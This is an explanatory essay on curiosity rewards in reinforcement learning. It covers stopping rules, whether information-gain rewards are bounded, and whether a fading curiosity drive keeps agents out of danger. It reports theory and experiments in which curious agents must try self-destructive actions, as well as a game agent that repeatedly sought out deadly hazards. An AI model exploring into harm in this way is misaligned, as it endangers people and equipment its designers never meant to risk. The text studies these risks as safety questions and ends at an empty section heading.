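Suppose the designers record how much confidence the model gave to the correct answer on each of 100 practice questions, and the tenth lowest figure is 0.15. On a new question, the robot keeps every answer to which the model gives a confidence of at least 0.15. If the new question comes from the same source as the practice ones, the correct answer will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, even if the model's confidence is unreliable. If the model gives four possible answers confidences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, three remain and the robot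 should keep looking. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, only one remains and the robot can stop.

This guarantee covers a single check. A robot that checks after every step has many chances to stop because of an overconfident prediction, so the calibration has to use whole explorations instead of single images. Even then, a robot that stops with one answer left will sometimes be wrong. The designers choose how often they will accept that, which in effect sets the reference point.

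In simulations and on a real robot, *Explore until Confident* performed better and explored more efficiently than baselines that didn't use the model to guide exploration or didn't calibrate its confidence. *EfficientEQA* (2024) instead stops the search when it finds the one image that decides the answer, which it detects as an outlier among the images the robot has collected so far. An unusual observation therefore ends the search, whereas a surprise-driven agent would be rewarded for it and encouraged to look for more like it.

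These robots stop in much the way that Loewenstein's theory says a curious person does, but they receive no reinforcement learning reward for closing the gap, and nothing in their stopping rules would lead them to take up questions of their own. Some researchers do reward language models for progress towards an answer, so the question affects what the model learns.

### The missing comparison

Patankar and colleagues, Ady and colleagues and Li and colleagues all report experiments, but none includes an agent rewarded for prediction error. A direct test would put such an agent and a gap-driven agent in the same environment and measure how much each one explores, what it learns and when it stops. The closest comparison is in the plume tasks, where the method with the falling weight did better than information gain alone. But that method also took into account what the readings were for, and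 in the task where some places carried a penalty, the greedy method did just as well without any curiosity.

Such an experiment would be hard to make fair. A surprise-driven agent needs only its own observations and something to predict, but the agent in the grid starts with a map and the location of every answer, the plume method starts with a complete list of possible sources, and the robots start with a question in plain English. An agent with the right question would walk past the television in the nine-room maze, but only because someone had chosen that question for it.

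## Does a curiosity reward run out?

An agent with a single question has nothing left to be curious about once it learns the answer. Most curious agents are rewarded for learning about their whole environment, and it is less obvious that they will ever finish. A reward can fade without having a finite total, so we need one argument that it fades and another that its total is finite.

### A cap on what there is to learn

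Suppose an agent starts with 2 bits of entropy about some unknown, and three observations bring this down to 1.2 bits, then 0.5, then 0. The gains are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 bits, which add up to the 2 bits it started with. In general, if H₀ is the entropy at the start and Hₙ the entropy after n observations,

total information gain = H₀ − Hₙ ≤ H₀,

because the entropy of a finite set of possibilities can't be negative. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, this becomes the chain rule of information theory. For an unknown θ and observations o₁ to oₙ,

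I(θ; o₁, …, oₙ) = I(θ; o₁) + I(θ; o₂ | o₁) + … + I(θ; oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁),

where I is the expected information gain and the upright bar means "given what the agent has already seen". Each observation therefore counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. *CIG* (2026) splits up the reward of an exploring agent in this way, comparing each step with the agent's stored data and also with the earlier steps of the same run. The agent can't get around the cap by choosing its actions cleverly, since it chooses them using only what it has already observed.

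For the robot with the screen, the box and the lever, the cap is 2.469 bits, of which 2 come from the box and 0.469 from the lever. The robot knows the screen is fair, so the screen adds nothing. But a robot rewarded for surprisal gets 1 bit from the screen at every step, so its total passes 2.469 bits on the third step and grows without limit.

The two totals differ only because of randomness. The formula for surprisal from Elmoznino and colleagues, added up over all steps, becomes

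total surprisal = total information gain + total randomness.

In a deterministic environment, the last term is zero, so an agent rewarded for surprisal also runs out of reward, provided its model predicts as well as the data allow.

The cap also limits how often the agent can expect to learn much. With 2.469 bits available, the robot can have on average no more than 246 steps at which it expects to gain 0.01 bits or more. The cap doesn't limit when those steps happen, so the robot could leave the box shut for a year.

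The cap holds in every run if the reward is the fall in entropy, but only on average if it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the divergence, a robot that pulls the lever and finds it live raises the probability of that possibility from 0.1 to 1 and earns a reward of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is more than the cap on the total reward. A harmless pull earns only 0.15 bits, and the average is again 0.469 bits.

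### Infinitely many possibilities

An infinite number of possibilities can still have finite entropy. Suppose a box holds one marble with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. Large numbers of marbles are so improbable that the entropy is only 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely outcomes.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, apply this to an agent, Inq, that considers every environment a computer program could generate. An environment's initial probability depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it, and falls by slightly more than half for each extra bit. The "slightly more" keeps the total entropy finite. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and since there is only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring tends to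 zero. This holds even in environments that never return to the same state, such as a conversation. It requires the true environment to be one of those Inq considers. The amount to learn is finite because of the initial probabilities Inq's designers chose, whatever the environment is like.

An agent can keep exploring forever even if the total information it expects to gain is finite. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that decides at the start of each episode whether to explore, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain by exploring. The information it expects from the episode is therefore at least proportional to the square of that probability. They prove that the sum of these squares is finite on average, but the sum of the probabilities may be infinite. For example,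 if the agent explored with probability 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the squares would add up to about 1.64. Yet it would explore on average about 7 times in the first thousand episodes and about 14 times in the first million, and it would never stop for good.

Their bound is also weaker if the agent initially thought the truth was unlikely, because it divides the entropy by the agent's initial probability for the truth. The live lever is a small example of this effect.

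### How fast the reward fades

Caron and colleagues study the reward for each step in environments where the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. They assume that the agent initially gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to the true one, and that its data can be enough to rule out the wrong ones. A robot that never leaves one room, for example, doesn't collect the data needed to rule out wrong functions for the rest of the building.

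Under these assumptions, the agent's beliefs converge to the true function and the information gain from another observation approaches zero. The value function, which gives the expected return from each state, then approaches the value function of the task alone. Until then, curiosity can still change the agent's actions. If one action gives a task reward of 0.50 and another gives 0.49, and η is 1, the agent will choose the second if its intrinsic reward is more than 0.01 higher.

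The speed depends on how smooth the function is. For one standard type of model, Caron and colleagues show that the reward shrinks with the number of observations n at the rate

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function. This is how much more data the agent needs for the rate to fall to a tenth:

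| Dimensions d | Smoothness α | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 times as much |
| 10 | 1 | a trillion times as much |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 times as much |

The rate applies to an agent that takes its observations passively or at random, so an agent that chooses them well can sometimes do better. These results describe what happens as the data grow without limit, and they don't give a step after which the reward is negligible. The rate leaves out a constant factor that the designer usually doesn't know.

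These results also don't show that the total curiosity reward is finite. The exponent of n in the formula is never below −1/2, and the sum of 1/√n grows without limit. The actual reward may fall faster than the formula does, so the total could still be finite, but that would need a separate proof.

Caron and colleagues also tested whether different rewards fade, using a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They added noise to its movements, either the same everywhere or stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While the car acted at random, the prediction error and the entropy of the predictions both levelled off well above zero. The expected information gain, which they estimated from disagreement among several models, fell towards zero with both kinds of noise.

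In a further test with the uneven noise, a car that planned ahead for information gain got out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for a car that planned for entropy. The information-gain reward therefore still guided the car well before it faded.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) also proves a bound for a finite amount of data. An agent exploring to learn how a system moves gains no more information in any episode than its average per episode up to that point. If it has gained 50 bits in 1,000 episodes, it gained at most 0.05 bits in the last one.

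A curiosity reward can also fade too soon. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) examines agents based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a single formula covers both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. After N tries of an action, the information gain from another try, which serves as the curiosity reward, is proportional to 1/N, but the agent may still be underestimating the action's value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. If both start at 1, after 10,000 tries the curiosity reward is 0.0001 while the possible underestimate is 0.01.

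The agent may abandon the best action after early bad luck because its curiosity is too weak to make it try that action again. If the weight on curiosity doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the probability of this doesn't shrink to zero. When it happens, the agent loses some reward in every later episode. A larger, carefully calibrated weight fixes the problem, but the resulting guarantee for information gain is no better than a method based on counting visits can achieve, unless the task's reward function changes.

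### A coin that never runs out

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case of a fading reward with an infinite total. Suppose the agent wants to know the exact probability of heads and starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Flips so far | Total information gained (bits) | Gain from the next flip (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 6.04 | 0.00007 |
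| 1,000,000 | 9.36 | 0.0000007 |

After the first few flips, each doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit of information about the coin's bias. The typical error in the agent's estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many flips halve the error and give the agent one more binary digit of the bias. The bias has infinitely many digits, so no finite entropy caps the total information gained. The total grows logarithmically, which is very slow but has no limit. In an environment with a thousand such coins, flipping each twice as often adds about 500 bits.

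The same would be true of the robot's screen if the robot didn't know how often white came up. The screen would distract it much less than it distracts a surprise-driven robot, but the robot would always have something left to learn from it.

Discounting makes any such sum finite, but it doesn't make the reward run out. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless supply of 1 bit per step is worth 10 bits. An agent watching the random screen calculates the same 10 bits at every step, however long it has been watching.

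### How the supply can reopen

All the guarantees above assume that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose an agent mistakes a fair coin for the bent one from the earlier example, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. It starts at 50:50 between the two, which is 1 bit of entropy. Each head multiplies the odds of the 90% theory by nine, and each tail cancels one head, so the agent is back at 50:50 whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal.

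In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the agent's beliefs will be at 50:50 before a flip an average of 80 times. Each of these flips moves its beliefs by 0.53 bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If that movement is the reward, the agent receives more than 40 bits in total from these flips, although it had only 1 bit to learn. If the reward is the fall in entropy, the total stays below 1 bit, because the agent loses reward whenever it becomes less certain. But each time it returns to 50:50, it expects to gain 0.53 bits from the next flip and is as curious as it was at the beginning.

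A changing world has a similar effect. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) describes maximizing information gain as the best approach for an environment that stays the same. Suppose that every night there is a 10% chance that someone replaces the object in the robot's box with one of the other three. A robot that looked inside yesterday has 0.63 bits of new uncertainty this morning. If it looks every day, it earns about 229 bits a year.

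It seems reasonable for the robot to keep checking the box. But if the box's present contents count as an unknown, the screen's present colour could too. Every look at the screen would then give 1 bit of information gain, and the noisy-TV problem would return. Information gain protects an agent from randomness only when the unknown is a lasting fact, such as how often the screen is white.

Answers can also raise new questions. The bookstore agent of Ady and colleagues never ran out because every visit gave it a new target, and an agent paid for open gaps has a reason to look for answers that raise further questions. In a simple model, every question is worth 2 bits and every answer raises m new questions on average. The expected total is then

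2 + 2m + 2m² + … = 2 / (1 − m), if m is less than 1.

If each answer raises an average of m = 0.5 new questions, the expected total is 4 bits. At m = 0.9 it is 20 bits, and at m = 1 or more it is infinite. The total also depends on how much the new questions matter. If every answer raises exactly one question, but each question matters half as much as the one before, the total is 4 bits. In Golman and Loewenstein's theory, the attention weight could reduce the importance of later questions in this way, although a surprising answer might instead increase their weight.

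None of this contradicts the entropy bound, which covers only the possibilities the agent considered at the start. The robot that hears a tune when it opens the box has learned something outside its list of four objects, and may now be curious about what makes the tune play. Inq avoids this problem because its initial beliefs already include every environment, and so every question that could come up, but agents that can run on a computer have to start with a shorter list.

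### Deciding what is worth knowing

The coin's total becomes finite again if the agent has a reference point, such as wanting to know only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. With ten equally likely answers, the agent can gain at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. For hundredths, the limit is 6.64 bits. Reaching the limit may still take a long time. If the true bias is 0.3001, the agent needs tens of millions of flips to be reasonably sure that the bias is above 0.3.

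A question about what to do can take even fewer bits to answer. An agent with two coins of unknown bias may only need to know which one lands heads more often, which is 1 bit of information however many digits the biases have. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), the source of the older method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, defines information gain as information about which action is best.

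With many actions, even identifying the best one may be too much to learn. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent choose its own learning target, which here means an action that is good enough. Their approach uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compressing a message when some errors are acceptable. Just as a photograph takes less space if it can lose some detail, an agent needs less information if it can accept an action slightly worse than the best.

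Suppose a robot is looking for treasure buried under one of 1,024 squares in a row, all equally likely, and loses a little reward for each square it misses by. Finding the exact square takes 10 bits of information. Finding the right block of 32 squares takes only 5, and digging in the middle of that block never misses by more than 16 squares. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits needed to keep the average loss below a chosen level.

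Arumugam and Van Roy's agent looks for the target with the lowest value of

L = bits needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall,

where the shortfall is the difference in reward between the best action and the target. The designer chooses β. If β is very small, the agent settles for acting at random, and if it is very large, the agent insists on finding the best action. At each step, the agent samples some environments that fit its observations so far, works out what to aim for in each, and then picks one of these environments at random and acts accordingly.

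Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the information an agent can gain about its targets is limited, on average, even if the target changes at every step. Each observation lowers L, on average, by the information it gives about the current target, and the agent switches targets only if doing so lowers L further. L starts no higher than the number of bits needed to identify the best action, and it can't fall below zero. The total information the agent gains about its successive targets therefore can't exceed that number of bits, on average.

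They also limit the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. With a suitable β, and for any target one might name, the expected regret over T steps is at most

2√(Γ × T × bits for the target) + 2 × T × ε.

Γ (the Greek letter gamma) limits how much squared regret the agent incurs per bit of information, and ε is the typical shortfall of the target. The first term is the regret from learning. Its per-step average shrinks as T grows, and choosing a target that needs a quarter as many bits halves it. The second term is the regret from accepting an imperfect target, and it continues at every step. With a shortfall of 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 0.02 per step, or 200 over 10,000 steps. An easy target therefore becomes less attractive than a precise one as the number of steps grows.

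In simulations with slot machines, including one with 250 of them, some values of β led the agent to the best machine faster than Thompson sampling, a standard method that always aims for the best. When β was too small, the agent often did well early on but ended up with a machine that was only fairly good. Letting β change during learning helped considerably in one type of simulation and slightly in another.

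The proofs cover only environments that stay the same and in which actions have no delayed consequences, such as slot machines. They exclude mazes, where a wrong turn affects everything that follows. The proofs also require that the agent's observations reveal no more about the target than the environment determines. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) includes the same condition in its definition of a learning target. The screen's colour at the seventh step fails this condition because nothing about the environment determines it in advance. The condition therefore rules out a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent is curious about the current colour.

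Fixing the question and the precision of the answer thus makes the total finite. In Arumugam and Van Roy's method, the question is always which action to take, and β sets the precision. An agent that seeks information about a whole world model may have neither a fixed question nor a fixed precision. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives an optimal way to explore for an agent learning a model of an unknown environment, but seeking a better model does not by itself determine when the model is good enough. The total is then finite only if the agent's initial beliefs make it so, as Inq's do.

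Even with a fixed question, the total reward depends on whether the agent is rewarded for closing the gap or penalized while it is open. Loewenstein's description of curiosity as a deprivation suggests a penalty. If the robot loses 2 points at every step until it knows what is in the box, and it can't open the box, its losses grow without limit. A discount factor of 0.9 caps the discounted loss at 20 points, so the robot would value an immediate answer at 20 points. A robot rewarded for information gain would value the same answer at 2 bits, and would expect no reward from the box after learning that it couldn't be opened.

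## Does a drive that runs out keep an agent from taking dangerous risks?

A robot that expects to gain only 2 bits of information from an answer may still risk its own destruction to get it. Whether it does depends on the reward per bit (η), the probability of destruction, and the penalty for destruction (C, in the same units as the reward).

### What the robot will risk

Consider again the robot with the screen, the box and the lever, and suppose it earns η for every bit of information about anything. It opens the box first, because the box is harmless and a live lever could deprive it of those 2 bits. Only the lever then has anything left to teach it. A pull earns 0.469η on average and has a 0.1 probability of costing C, so the robot pulls if

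0.1 × C < 0.469 × η, or C < 4.69η.

A robot paid only for learning what is in the box has no reason to touch the lever, even if destruction costs it nothing.

If the box is locked and the robot can get the key only by pulling the lever, it has a 0.9 probability of surviving the pull and then learning 2 bits. A pull is therefore worth 1.8η to it, and it pulls whenever C is below 18η. Giving an agent a narrow question thus removes the risks it would take out of idle interest, but keeps those needed to answer the question. If C is 10η, the robot with wide interests leaves the lever alone in the original set-up, while the robot with one question and a locked box pulls it.

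The difference grows as the lever becomes safer:

| Probability that the lever is live | Pulls out of idle interest if C is below | Pulls to get the key if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2η | 2η |
| 1 in 10 | 4.69η | 18η |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1η | 198η |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.4η | 1,998η |

When the lever is almost certainly harmless, the robot learns almost nothing about it from a pull, so a modest C is enough to stop idle pulling at nearly any probability of danger. But the key is worth 2 bits however safe the lever is, so the C needed to deter a robot that wants the key grows about tenfold each time the danger becomes ten times less likely.

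This makes idle curiosity look fairly harmless, but only because pulling this lever reveals so little. If a harmless pull also opened a room containing 100 bits of new information, the robot with wide interests would pull whenever C was below about 905η. The robot that is curious only about the box would ignore the room. Limiting curiosity to a narrow question therefore protects most when dangerous things are also interesting.

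The robot's caution also depends on whether it earns a reward for closing the gap or loses points while the gap is open. Suppose the robot loses 2 points at every step until it knows what is in the box, and pulling the lever opens the box at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, never finding out would lose it 20 points in total. A harmless pull ends the penalty, but so does a fatal one, because a destroyed robot loses no more points. Pulling therefore saves 20 points either way, and the robot pulls whenever C is below 200 points. A robot that earned 1 point per bit would pull only if C were below 18 points. Taking Loewenstein's idea of deprivation literally would therefore make the robot much less cautious.

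A robot rewarded for surprisal won't pull the lever even if C is zero, because destruction would cut it off from the random screen. With the same discount factor, watching the screen forever is worth 10η. If the robot pulls the lever instead, it gets 0.469η now and has a 0.9 probability of returning to the screen at the next step, for a total expected value of 8.57η. The noisy-TV problem therefore keeps this robot out of danger. But if the screen were off and only the lever could switch it back on, the robot would pull whenever C was below about 86η.

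A finite supply of curiosity reward does limit risk in one way. Suppose the robot can always choose to do nothing, and B bits remain for it to learn. Ignoring any reward from the task, a plan that destroys the robot with probability q can be worth following only if

q < η × B / C.

With 2.469 bits left to learn and C at 100η, the robot will reject any plan it thinks has more than a 2.5% chance of destroying it. As it learns, B shrinks and the limit gets stricter. However, q and C are the robot's own figures. The robot will pull a dangerous lever if it wrongly believes the lever is safe, and it will ignore harm to a bystander if C leaves that harm out.

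### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that must learn to do well without knowing in advance what is dangerous. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Such an environment has no traps, so the agent can recover from every mistake.

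Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent may face any environment that a computer program could generate, including one with random events, and the environment never restarts. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and value means the expected discounted return, scaled to the same range.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall, averaged over its lifetime, approaches zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine must tend to 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep going back to the worse machine as long as those visits become a vanishing share of the total.

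These standards are lenient because they compare the agent only with what is possible from where it is now. An agent in a trap meets them once it does as well as any agent could in the trap.

The theorem also relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the real environment leads to a value that approaches 1. Such a value would mean almost the highest possible reward from then on. The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward from time to time, even infinitely often.

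Now imagine a strongly optimal agent that keeps passing a certain button. It has pressed the button five times and will never press it again. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press. After that, every reward is 1 forever.
2. If a program can generate the real environment, a slightly longer one can generate the second, so the agent's guarantee covers that environment too.
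3. Because the agent never presses the button a sixth time, it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it is therefore always one press away from a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps its actual value some distance below that. The agent isn't strongly optimal there after all.

The same argument applies after five thousand presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. It also applies to a longer sequence of actions, provided a program could specify the sequence and recognise the recurring situation in which the agent is to start it. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma.

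To finish the proof, suppose a situation keeps recurring, and a fixed series of actions starting from it has at least a 10% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent must try that series infinitely often. Its chance of surviving is at most 35% after ten attempts, less than one in 37,000 after a hundred, and zero with unlimited attempts. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities to destroy itself disappear, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated.

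Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can't destroy itself. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which loses nothing by this, but they have in mind an agent acting in the real world, where ordinary objects give people the means to kill themselves. They mention that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous in this way. An agent with no access to anything so dangerous would have lost much of its normal ability to act.

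The theorem covers any event, such as a fire in the laboratory, not just destruction. It shows that either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker, because the opportunities may continue as long as they don't recur regularly. The theorem sets no time limit in either case, so an agent could satisfy it and still outlast its designers by a very long time.

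The robot's lever is a milder case, because someone set the wiring beforehand and one pull shows what the lever does. A strongly optimal robot that kept passing the lever would still have to pull it once, whatever the value of C.

Inq is the clearest example of why a fading drive doesn't prevent this. Its probability of exploring tends to zero, yet Cohen and colleagues proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it. Even after a thousand harmless pulls of a lever, Inq still assigns a tiny probability to an environment in which the next pull changes everything, so it always has a little more to learn. When it explores, it follows the plan from which it expects the most information, without subtracting anything for the harm that might result. The limit on q calculated above doesn't hold for an agent that explores this way.

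Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. Agents could earn one point at a time from dispensers at least five moves from the start, but each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. Inq and two weakly optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, they averaged less reward than an agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

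### Agents that escape the theorem

One way to avoid dangerous exploration is to give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the environments it considers possible and weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

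Cohen and colleagues give a small example of such a decision. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two actions. The safe one always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a probability of 1/2 that it never starts paying. The agent gives a probability of 1/4 to the possibility that it pays from the very beginning. Trying it once at the start is then worth

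0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent never tries again. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could have had for the rest of its existence, and it will never find out.

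People accept this kind of ignorance too. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A strongly optimal agent that kept returning to such a height would eventually have to jump.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the robot that only asks about the box, for the same reason, since it will never discover whether the lever leads to something better. Nor does it apply to the curious game-playing agents described earlier, since nobody has proved anything like optimality for them in every computable environment. All of these agents could still be destroyed, though the theorem doesn't make it certain.

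One of the paper's authors presented it in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader replied that if asymptotic optimality is so dangerous, designers could aim for Bayes-optimality instead and let the agent decide when exploring is worthwhile. The author agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and staying safe, but doubted that it would necessarily strike the right one. How much it explores depends on its initial beliefs, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of initial beliefs.

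In the locked-box example, those beliefs can determine whether the robot pulls the lever. Let C be 1,000η. If the robot thinks the lever has a 1% chance of being live, it leaves the lever alone, because it would pull only if C were below 198η. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, the threshold is 1,998η and it pulls. Both choices are Bayes-optimal, though the lever may be equally dangerous in both cases. Bayes-optimality is a good answer to the theorem, but the agent's safety then depends on how well it estimates dangers it has never met.

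Another reader objected that the theorem demands too much, since it concerns agents that would do well even if the laws of physics changed tomorrow. The reader argued that we know they won't, so an agent could do well in our universe with far less exploration. The author replied that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty present the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection weakens the theorem as a prediction about practical machines, because the proof relies on environments that become perfect after the next press of a button. An agent that ruled out such environments could stop pressing, but it would still need a way to learn which unfamiliar things are dangerous without trying them.

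### Skulls and laser gates

The theorem concerns idealised agents that no computer could run, but Burda and colleagues saw risky behaviour in a real program, the distillation agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

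Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience, which makes the intrinsic reward last longer there than in safe places. If this is right, a fading reward can itself lead an agent towards danger. As the safe parts of the game become familiar, a growing share of the remaining reward comes from the places where the agent has spent the least time, and it may have spent little time in some of them because they are deadly.

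The intrinsic reward recorded during one game fits this explanation. Many of its peaks coincided with recognisable events, including four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from an enemy.

The agent also had very little to lose, because its sum of curiosity rewards carried on into the next game. It could earn no more points after losing a game, but it had already collected the points it knew how to get. In terms of the robot example, C was close to zero. The observation is therefore weak evidence about what a curious agent would do if destruction were permanent or meant a large loss. Burda and colleagues also don't report how often the behaviour occurred or how often it killed the agent, and they didn't test their explanation.

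Curiosity about prediction errors can also make an agent more careful when what follows death is predictable, as it probably was for the *Super Mario Bros.* agent that learned to dodge enemies. Whether this kind of curiosity makes an agent bold or careful seems to depend on what happens after a fatal mistake, and most game designers have the player start again.

Neither these games nor the grid with traps shows which kind of curiosity does more harm. The grid experiment included no agent driven by prediction error, and it compared average rewards instead of counting falls. The distillation agent was not compared with a gap-driven agent, and the bookstore agent of Ady and colleagues moved through a grid with no dangers. A side-by-side test of harm would need to use real traps, give both agents the same penalty for falling in, and count each agent's falls for a given amount learned. It would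 also need to place some dangers on the way to the answer and others off to the side, because, based on the lever calculations, a narrow question should help only with those off to the side.

### People who risk electric shocks

There is more evidence about people. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) argues that curious people will act to resolve an uncertainty even when they expect the result to be bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes their experiments. In the first, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from another study, and could click them to pass the time. Some students saw five red-stickered pens that gave an electric shock and five green-stickered pens that didn't. The others saw ten yellow-stickered pens and knew only that some had batteries.

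Students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average, while those with marked pens clicked about three, one green and two red. This could be because someone who wants to try one live pen and one dead pen will usually need more clicks if the pens are unmarked. A second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, addressed this by giving every participant ten pens of each colour, so anyone who wanted to feel one shock could click a red pen and stop. Participants clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the marked ones.

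An information gap explains this result quite well, because each yellow pen is a separate question with two possible answers, and clicking one pen doesn't settle the others. It explains less well why students in the first experiment clicked more red pens than green ones, when they knew what both would do. They may have wondered what the shock felt like.

Curiosity didn't make the participants happier. In a third experiment, they could click 48 buttons to play sounds. Some buttons were labeled with their sound, either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard, while others had a question mark and could play either. People who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, and people who saw mostly labeled ones clicked about 28. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In an online experiment with hidden pictures of insects, participants who first had to predict how they would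 feel about their choice revealed fewer pictures and ended up happier. This suggests that people often don't consider the unpleasant consequences at all until something prompts them to, whereas a robot with a high C in its formula would take them into account without a prompt.

Not every shock experiment finds a special attraction to uncertainty. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants could choose among four kinds of shock, including one of random strength, and showed no clear preference for the random kind. A large majority tried all four, and many said in interviews that they had been curious, for instance about how two of the shocks would compare.

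In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) measured how people weigh curiosity against a known risk. Participants watched short videos of magic tricks and rated how curious they were about the solutions. After each trick, a wheel of fortune showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%. Those who accepted the gamble might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. They had already felt a sample of the shock, and the electrodes stayed attached throughout. In other rounds, the prize was food, and the participants had arrived hungry.

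The 32 participants in the first experiment took fewer gambles as the chance of a shock rose, but more when they were more curious. For each unit increase in the curiosity rating, the odds that a participant would accept a gamble were about 3.2 times as high. The figure for the desirability of food was 3.1, so curiosity about a magic trick affected their choices about as much as appetite did. A later group of 61, whose brains the researchers scanned, also gambled more when they were more curious, though food had the stronger effect. About half of this group saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks.

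Curiosity did not seem to make the gamble look safer than it was. Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chances of winning before each decision. Their estimates followed the odds on the wheel and showed no sign of depending on how curious they were. The data were about 175 times more probable if curiosity about the tricks had no effect on the estimates than if it had one. People seem to have known the risk and accepted it because they valued the answer, as the robot does with the lever.

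These participants had a definite question and a clear point at which an answer would satisfy them, but they still gambled. They took the risk because they had a gap to close. However, the experiments involved only brief, mild harms, and participants could reasonably assume that no university would let them be seriously injured, so the results don't show that people would risk their lives to learn how a magic trick works.

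Information gaps can also make people avoid gambles. Golman, Nikolos Gurney and Loewenstein argued in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* (2021) that taking a gamble makes people pay more attention to how it will turn out. In the formula given earlier, utility is w × (v − H). Suppose someone is offered a fair bet on a coin toss, which has an entropy H of 1 bit, and finds the outcomes neither pleasant nor unpleasant to think about, so v is 0. If betting raises the attention weight w from 0.2 to 0.8, utility falls from −0.2 to −0.8, and the person will turn down the bet to avoid thinking about the outcome. If the outcomes are pleasant to think about, with v at 2, betting raises utility from 0.2 to 0.8 and the person will want to bet.

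The same theory therefore predicts both caution and risk-taking. In the experiments with magic tricks, people already had a question and the gamble offered a chance to answer it, whereas a bet on a coin creates a question the person could have avoided. An agent built on this theory would be careful about risks that raise unpleasant questions, but it would still take risks that could answer a question it already has.

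### Could curiosity make a powerful AI safe?

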